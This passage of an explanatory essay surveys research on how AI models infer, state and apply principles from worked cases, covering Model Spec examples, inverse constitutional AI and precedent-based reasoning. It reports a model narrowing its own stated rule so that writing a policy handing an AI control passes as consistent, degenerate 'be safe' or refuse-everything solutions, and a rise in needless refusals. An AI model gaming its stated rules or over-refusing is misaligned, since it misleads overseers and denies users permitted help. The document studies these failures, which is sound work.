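Yang and colleagues also had the language model make the final decision using the same rules. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy over the six tasks.

| What makes the final decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The formula | 73.5% |
| The model, given the rules | 70.8% |
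| The model, given the rules and their weights | 68.6% |
| The model, given the rules, their weights and the formula's answer | 71.7% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the formula, because the model had the fitted weights as well as the rules. The model did worse with the weights than without them. Even when the prompt included the formula's answer, the model lost more by overriding it than it gained. There were exceptions with other models, such as Qwen3-Next-80B, which, given the rules and weights, was slightly better than the formula at predicting which headlines people would click.

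This method can handle a word like "reasonable", which ordinary code can't, but a language model still decides whether each rule applies. If the model consistently misreads a rule, the regression can give that rule less weight but can't correct the reading. The weights can also be less informative than they look. The final system for headlines had three rules, about surprise, relatable situations and urgency, with weights of 0.039, 0.005 and 0. Together they could move the predicted probability by only about one percentage point in either direction.

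### Training a model to describe its choices

The methods so far change who or what applies a rule, but training can instead change how a model describes itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences to describe. They invented 100 characters, each making a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a flat. They assigned each character five random weights for features such as ceiling height, then trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

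When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained models' answers had almost no correlation with those weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In ArticulateRules, by contrast, GPT-3 still couldn't state most of the rules it hadn't been trained on after similar training on explanations.

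*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that the training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. It also notes that a model might achieve this by recalling a stored fact about its preferences, without access to the process behind a choice. This may not matter much for predicting what a model will do, as long as the stored fact stays accurate.

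Some models learn to describe their preferences without training on reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model learned random preferences from choices alone, and its reports eventually matched them well, with a faithfulness score of 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose correctly, but their faithfulness scores were negative. Size may therefore explain some of the failures in earlier experiments with small models.

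### Rewarding agreement

Correct reports are available only when researchers already know the rule. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them, because it rewards a model when its statement agrees with its behaviour. The model describes how it handles a certain kind of request and, in a separate context, answers a request of that kind, so it can't infer the rule from its own answers. A score *φ* measures how well the description and the answer agree.

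Explanation training rewards a model for stating rules that match its behaviour, which stays roughly fixed, while behaviour training rewards answers that match a roughly fixed stated rule. A mixed version does both.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of them, it learned only from sequences of flips and never saw the probability. Explanation training then asked it for the probability *p* and compared its answer with a sequence of *h* heads and *t* tails that it had generated itself:

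*φ* = (*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)) / (*h* + *t*)

This score is highest when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), the share of heads the model produced. For 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 gives a score of −0.61 and stating 0.5 gives −0.69.

This training left out ten of the coins. On those ten, the fit between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so training on the model's own behaviour worked about as well as training on the true answers, at least on these ten coins. The stated probabilities were still typically off by about 15 percentage points.

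In the second experiment, the model stated in ordinary language how it handled categories of sensitive request, such as those involving privacy or stereotypes. Eight copies of the model then judged whether its responses followed the stated rule. Each copy was told to take a different moral outlook, so that they would disagree about a vague rule. To test the results, Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read a stated rule and write new requests that the model should refuse under that rule. The original model refused 36% of these requests, compared with 62% after behaviour training and 92% after explanation training. The increase after explanation training occurred mostly because the model's rules described more accurately what it refused.

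Gemini also predicted how the model would respond to 400 borderline requests, a fifth of them from categories left out of training. When Gemini was given the stated rule, its predictions were about 71% accurate for the original model and 95% after explanation training. After behaviour training they were about 72% accurate, lower than the 78.5% Gemini achieved without seeing the rule.

### What agreement can leave out

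A rule that describes a model's behavior more accurately isn't necessarily a better rule. One request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue. The original model stated a rule about not describing its inner workings, then wrote the policy. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy, but it had narrowed its rule for requests about human control of AI to things like credit card hacking and suicide methods, so the policy no longer broke the rule. All eight judges found the rule and the answer consistent, even though their instructions were to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request.

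Behaviour training made the model refuse this request and made it safer in general. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. But it's doubtful that the model was following its stated rule more closely, because the rule it stated after this training was about not claiming to be conscious, which doesn't require it to refuse to write a company policy. Pres and colleagues suggest that trying to satisfy vague rules made the model more cautious in general. When they rewarded responses that the judge approved without seeing any stated rule, the model did slightly better on Gemini's refusal test than it did after behaviour training.

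Rewarding agreement can also produce empty solutions. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often settled on the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific criteria and penalising needless refusals. That wasn't enough for Qwen3-8B. It complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and explanation training did little to help Gemini predict what the model would refuse.

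## What this means for guidelines taught through worked cases

An instruction to be careful with medical questions can be interpreted in many ways. Worked cases narrow the interpretations by showing how the developer would handle particular requests. In most of the puzzle experiments, researchers knew the intended rule and could check every answer against it. A developer usually has no exact rule to check against and can't foresee most of the requests users will send.

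### How AI companies use cases

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, contains both principles and worked cases. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a typical case is a short prompt with two responses, one that complies with the Spec and one that violates it. In one case, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the violating one first asks the user to think about the ethics of the business. OpenAI uses relatively few cases and often picks hard prompts near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. It compares the Spec to a constitution that needs rulings on situations its writers didn't foresee.

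The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes specific instructions as templates for handling conflicts between goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version, released in October 2026, groups the guidance around five values to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new cases have overdetermined answers, meaning any sensible principle would lead to the same response. Such cases don't show what to do when principles conflict.

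Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad ways to guide a model: give it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good judgement. In a recorded conversation, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss why Anthropic relied more on practical judgement than on rigid rules, and whether "case law", meaning past decisions that guide later ones, might develop around the document. A company that relies on judgement may need cases even more than one that relies on rules, because it has to show what good judgement looks like.

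### Three claims behind the method

The argument for teaching a model through cases rests on three claims:

1. The model infers the principle behind the cases.
2. People can read that principle and check it.
3. The model applies the principle to new cases.

If all three claims are true, a developer can decide how to handle a few dozen requests, read the model's account of what connects them, correct any misunderstanding and leave later requests to the model. The argument fails if any one is false, and experiments have found cases where each one fails.

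### Six requests about medicine doses

Suppose the developer of a health app teaches a model with these six decisions:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| A nurse asks for the usual adult dose of ibuprofen | Give the figure |
| A pharmacist asks for the daily limit on a packet of paracetamol | Give the figure |
| A doctor asks for the usual dose of a hay fever medicine for a child | Give the figure |
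| A man with a headache asks how far he can exceed the limit on the packet | Refer him to a pharmacist |
| A parent asks about giving a child a double dose to help with sleep | Refer the parent to a pharmacist |
| A student asks about taking three times the usual dose before an exam | Refer the student to a pharmacist |

Both "give the figure to people who work in healthcare" and "give the figure if the dose is within the limits on the label" fit all six decisions. If a parent who doesn't work in healthcare asks for the label dose of paracetamol for a six-year-old, a model that inferred the first principle will send the parent to a pharmacist, and a model that inferred the second will give the figure.

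Four simple rules fit the six decisions. The developer might care only about the person's job, care only about the label, require both, or accept either. The cases don't show which rule is right because they include only healthcare workers asking about label doses and other people asking about higher ones. A hundred more cases of the same two kinds would still fit all four rules. Decisions on the parent's request and on a nurse's request for a dose above the label limit would leave only one rule. Real requests differ in many more ways, and ten yes-or-no features would make 1,024 kinds of request.

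This is a practical case of underdetermination, and Mowshowitz criticizes the new Model Spec cases for the same weakness. A defender of worked cases can answer that a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people handle medicines, so it probably wouldn't infer that it should refuse to give a parent a figure printed on the packet. The developer can also attach a reason to each decision. If the note on the double dose reads "unsafe without medical advice", the job principle becomes much less plausible.

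That answer works best when the developer wants what most people would want. Familiar norms help less when a developer wants something unusual, such as an app that never gives doses to parents because a regulator has forbidden it. The examples may also have no single principle behind them. If three people decided the six requests for three different reasons, a model that infers one principle has inferred something none of them had in mind.

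### Whether the stated principle is the real one

Suppose the model now states the label principle, and the developer approves it. The experiments on articulation give reason to doubt that this statement describes how the model decides. GPT-3, for example, learned to classify strings accurately but couldn't state the rules it was using. If the statement is plausible but false, the developer may be worse off than with no statement, because approving it could make further testing seem unnecessary.

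Developers can write the principle themselves instead of relying on the model's statement of it. OpenAI does this and describes people, rather than models, as the Spec's main audience. Anyone can then read and dispute the principle, which is an advantage, but the model may have inferred a different principle from the one OpenAI intends. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

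Training can also make a model's statements of its rules more accurate, as Pres and colleagues' explanation training did. But the same training led the model to narrow a rule until it allowed a response that the original might have excluded, so more accurate statements help only if somebody reads the rules and objects to the bad ones.

### Twenty correct decisions in a row

A model that has inferred the label principle and stated it correctly can still misapply it. The 2025 Model Spec distinguishes between a model that pursues the wrong objective and one that understands the task but makes an execution error, such as giving an incorrect medication dosage.

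If a model applies the principle correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct decisions in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting all twenty right, the model would need to be correct about 99.7% of the time on each decision.

The 95% figure may be too low for a rule this simple. On ConceptARC's text puzzles, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about that well when they stated the intended rule, and a grid offers far more chances for error than a choice between two responses. A run of twenty may also be the wrong measure, because if the requests come from twenty different people, one mistake doesn't affect the other nineteen answers.

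Getting every decision in a run right matters when a single mistake is serious or when one user can try repeatedly. If errors are independent, someone who words a forbidden request twenty different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong decision. If errors instead cluster, for example on liquid medicines, average accuracy could look good while some users always get bad answers.

### Extracting principles from recorded choices

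Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tested something close to the whole argument. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge responses during training. Findeis and colleagues reversed the process. They started with pairs of responses and a record of which response somebody preferred, and had a model work out a constitution from those choices:

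1. A model reads each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The procedure drops principles that do more harm than good or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best of the rest, usually five.

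A model then reads the constitution and chooses between the responses in each pair. The constitution's score, called agreement, is the percentage of recorded choices that the model reproduces. Qiu and colleagues similarly scored a rule by the share of examples it got right. The table shows average agreement; guessing would score 50%.

| Recorded choices | Model making the new choices | No constitution | With the extracted constitution |
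|---|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38 | 87 |
| Ordinary human preferences | GPT-4o | 73 | 68 |
| The same human preferences, reversed | GPT-4o | 27 | 66 |
| The same human preferences, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 39 |

The invented preferences came from three known principles, and the extracted constitutions often closely resembled those principles. This is good evidence that a model can recover simple principles from cases, although the researchers scored these constitutions on the same 30 pairs they had extracted them from. The other three rows use new pairs.

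GPT-4o did slightly worse on ordinary human preferences when it had the constitution. Its judgments already matched those preferences fairly well, and five short principles probably left some of them out.

The test with reversed preferences separates finding principles from applying them, because GPT-4o wrote the constitutions for both models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had usable principles that went against its usual preferences, but it mostly failed to follow them and barely improved. GPT-4o scored 66% with its constitution, but simply reversing the choices it made without one would have scored 72%, so the extracted principles gave no advantage over that simple rule.

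A high score also doesn't show that a principle was anyone's reason for choosing. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well. In half of their runs on ordinary preferences, the constitution included a principle that favoured wordy or repetitive responses. The people choosing probably didn't want padding. Longer responses may have contained more useful information, much as the healthcare workers in the dose example happened to ask about label doses. A developer who trained a model on the extracted principle would get a model that padded its responses whether or not the padding was useful.

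*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), one of several successors to *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reports that the extracted principles were often too specific to the single pair that prompted them. It describes a version in which the model sees several related pairs at once.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying principles that a model had already found, using three sets of human preferences. The method matters because a list like "prefer accurate responses" and "prefer short responses" doesn't settle what to do when the accurate response is the longer one. In one method, a model read all the principles together and chose a response. In the other, a model chose a response under each principle separately, and the majority decided. The two methods made the same choice only 73% of the time,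 even though they used the same principles.

Models then rewrote weak principles after seeing examples of where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 61% to 65%, while that of the model that read the whole constitution rose only from 65% to 66%. Clearer principles seem to leave less to interpretation.

Words like "accurate" can also mean different things to different models. When two models both considered one of the original principles relevant, they favoured the same response about 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the text. But a single model favoured the same response only about 81% of the time when it judged the same pairs again, so inconsistency within each model could account for most of the disagreement between models. That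 may worry developers more, because a principle can't produce consistent decisions if a model applies it differently from one attempt to the next, however well people understand it.

### Deciding by comparison with past cases

Another design leaves out the stated principle. The model compares a new request with decided ones and follows the decisions in the most similar cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces this approach to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on analogy. The main attraction is that people can often agree about a particular case without agreeing on a principle, so the developer doesn't have to find one everybody accepts. Reviewers can also look at the cases a decision relied on, so they don't have to check whether a stated principle is the one behind the decision.

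Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build the necessary collection of cases, using legal advice as an example. They gathered 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which features of a question affect how an AI system should respond. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions, changing one feature at a time. In one question, the owner of a mobile game company asks for a legal strategy. In the new versions, the game's advertisers collect no data about players, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful responses are, from an outright refusal to a detailed answer.

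Changing one feature at a time is a good way to produce cases that separate rival principles. In the dose example, the nurse could become a parent while the label dose stays the same. But Feng and colleagues also suggest that questions people have no firm view on may make poor precedents. Removing those questions makes the collection more reliable, but some of them may be the borderline cases a model most needs.

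*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested decision-making by analogy to past cases, with both people and GPT-4 Turbo as judges. In three tasks, the judges decided whether to keep or remove comments on a Reddit forum. In the other two, they rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5, aiming to match the ratings of people with a particular experience of online abuse. For each new item, software found the 15 past items with the most similar text. The judge marked which of these were relevant precedents, and the most common decision among them became the final decision. In the comparison condition, the judge used written guidelines instead.

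The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

| Whose decisions the judge had to match | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of a forum about video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of a forum about the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of a forum about personal conflicts | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but had not been targets of them | 16.7 | 23.6 |
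| Raters who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for the forum about personal conflicts, but the samples were small. Human judges for the coronavirus forum, for example, saw a single batch of ten comments.

The comparison also favoured precedents because the past decisions came from the same moderators or raters whose judgement the experiment was trying to match. The written guidelines for toxicity were the same for both groups of raters, so they couldn't show that one group gave higher ratings than the other. Some of the improvement must come from this extra information about each group. A fairer test would extract a principle from the past decisions and compare a judge using that principle with one using the decisions directly.

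In four of the five groups, people who saw the precedents but could decide as they liked did no better than people using guidelines. The improvement appeared only when the precedents they had marked as relevant determined the decision. These people could evidently identify useful precedents and then fail to follow them, much as a model can state the right rule and misapply it. The forum about personal conflicts was again an exception, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines.

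Analogy can also mislead, because similar wording doesn't guarantee a relevant similarity. The parent who wants the label dose of paracetamol sounds much more like the parent asking about a double dose than like any of the healthcare workers. A model that reasons from the most similar cases could copy the earlier referral for that reason alone. In Chen and Zhang's method, the judge can reject a misleading precedent, but it also sees the outcome of each past case. A model could therefore select the cases that support the decision it already prefers.

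### Rules or reasons in the law of precedent

Legal theorists have long disagreed about what a past decision commits later courts to, and their dispute closely matches the choice between these two designs. Larry Alexander, in *Constrained by Precedent* (1989), argues that a precedent binds through a rule. Later courts must apply the earlier court's rule even when they dislike the result, unless they have the power to overrule it. Such rules let people predict how courts will decide. Likewise, if the developer of the health app had announced the rule "give figures only to healthcare workers", the model would have to refer the parent to a pharmacist. Alexander doubts that similarity alone could constrain a court, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others.

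In *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argues that courts don't treat precedents as rules. Even a court that can't overrule a precedent can distinguish it, which means deciding differently because the new case differs in a way that matters. According to Lamond, a later court must accept that the earlier court's reasons justified its decision on the facts of that case, and then ask whether the new facts justify a different decision.

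John Horty turned this idea into a formal test in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). Suppose a court decides for one side because of a reason *U*, although the facts also include a reason *V* for the other side. The decision ranks *U* above *V*, written *V* < *U*. Later courts may decide as they think best, as long as they don't contradict a ranking from an earlier decision.

Under Horty's test, the six dose requests leave the developer free to decide the parent's request either way. If working in healthcare and staying within the label limit are reasons to give a figure, and their opposites are reasons to refer, then the healthcare workers had both reasons for a figure and everyone else had both reasons for a referral. No decision required weighing one reason against another, so the six cases establish no useful ranking of the reasons.

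If the developer gives the parent the figure because the dose is within the label limit, this decision creates a ranking:

no healthcare job < within the label limit

The model must now give label doses to other people outside healthcare, unless a new reason appears. If the next parent says the child has liver disease, the model can refer that parent without contradicting the ranking. The nurse's request for a dose above the limit is still undecided, because nobody has weighed a healthcare job against an excessive dose.

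A model that extracts a principle will decide the first parent's request, and the developer may never notice that the cases left it open. A system that tracks reasons could detect the gap and refer the request to a person, but somebody has to record the reason for every past decision, and a model still has to recognise which reasons are present in a new request. Chen and Zhang's judges marked which precedents applied but not why, so their experiment doesn't test this kind of system.

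Horty proved that the test based on reasons allows exactly the same decisions as a version of the rule view in which later courts can narrow an earlier rule, as long as the narrowed rule still fits all the past cases. Giving a model the same freedom to narrow rules is risky, because a model that can always add an exception can justify a great many decisions. GPT-4 often repaired a bad rule by adding an exception for the example it had got wrong.

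### Testing which principle a model has learned

A developer can test for these failures by listing the rival principles that fit the decided cases and then writing new requests on which they disagree. For the health app, these are the parent asking for a label dose and the nurse asking for a dose above the limit. The developer, who intends the label principle, then takes three measurements in separate conversations:

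- The model responds to the new requests without stating a principle, and the developer compares its responses with the intended ones.
- The model states the principle behind the six decisions, and the developer compares it with the intended principle.
- Another model or a person applies the stated principle to the new requests, and the developer compares those decisions with the model's own.

The right fix depends on the result. If the model refers the parent, gives the nurse the figure and states the job principle, it has inferred the wrong principle and needs cases that rule it out. If it handles both requests correctly but states the job principle, its explanation doesn't match its behaviour, so the developer shouldn't use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere. If it states the label principle but gives the nurse the figure, it may have misapplied that principle or may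 never have been using it. Putting the label principle in the prompt helps to show which. If the model still gives the nurse the figure, it has trouble applying the principle. If it now refers the nurse, it probably hadn't been using the principle before.

The developer should also repeat each request with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different medicine or a more polite tone, and count how often the model gets every version right.

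Passing a few tests shows little about reliability. A model with an error rate of nearly 14% would still get all twenty of twenty independent requests right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on twenty requests can't rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a model has a 95% chance of making twenty correct decisions in a row, testers would need nearly 1,200 tests without an error. Those tests would also have to resemble the requests that users send.

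OpenAI's published test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), covers 225 parts of the Model Spec but uses only 596 prompts, an average of fewer than three per part. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, using the Spec and a short note on what counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

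Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. Because the test scores only behaviour, it can show that a model broke an instruction, but not whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it and still failed to follow it. They say the grading notes could help here, because comparing grades given with and without a note shows whether the grading model reads the Spec as intended.

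### How far the puzzle results carry over

Examples can fit more than one rule, which is as much a problem for norms as for puzzles. But the error rates from puzzles may not carry over to norms, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results.

Models know far more about ordinary norms than about invented grammars. GPT-4o matched 73% of human choices without any constitution, but it had no comparable knowledge from which to work out that the invented word "siun" means BLUE. Applying a norm also tends to take fewer steps than doing a long calculation or applying a recursive grammar. Checking a dose against a label, for example, is more like applying the short text rules that recent models handle well. But large rulebooks are harder because one rule can trigger another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made many errors on such chains.

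Familiarity can also work against a developer. A model that struggles to add in base 9 because it is used to base 10 may also struggle to follow an unusual company policy because it is used to the common one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure with reversed preferences is a direct example involving norms, though the model is now very old. Developers are most exposed to this problem when their policies differ from common practice in only a few situations, because the model will look reliable in all the others.

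Most of the puzzle experiments also put the examples in the prompt, while AI companies use their guidelines in training, often with far more data. The fine-tuning experiments gave mixed results. GPT-3.5 could describe many of the functions it had learned, but smaller models couldn't state the rules of an invented board game. It isn't clear which result is the better guide to a large model trained on thousands of decisions about sensitive requests.

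The largest difference between puzzles and guideline cases is that puzzles have right answers. Two conscientious pharmacists could disagree about whether to give a worried parent a figure slightly above the label limit, and a model that agrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. For requests like that, developers need several people to decide each test case independently. If those people agree with each other 85% of the time, a model that agrees with them 85% of the time may be doing as well as another person would. A score of 95% against one person's decisions might only mean that the model has learned that person's habits.
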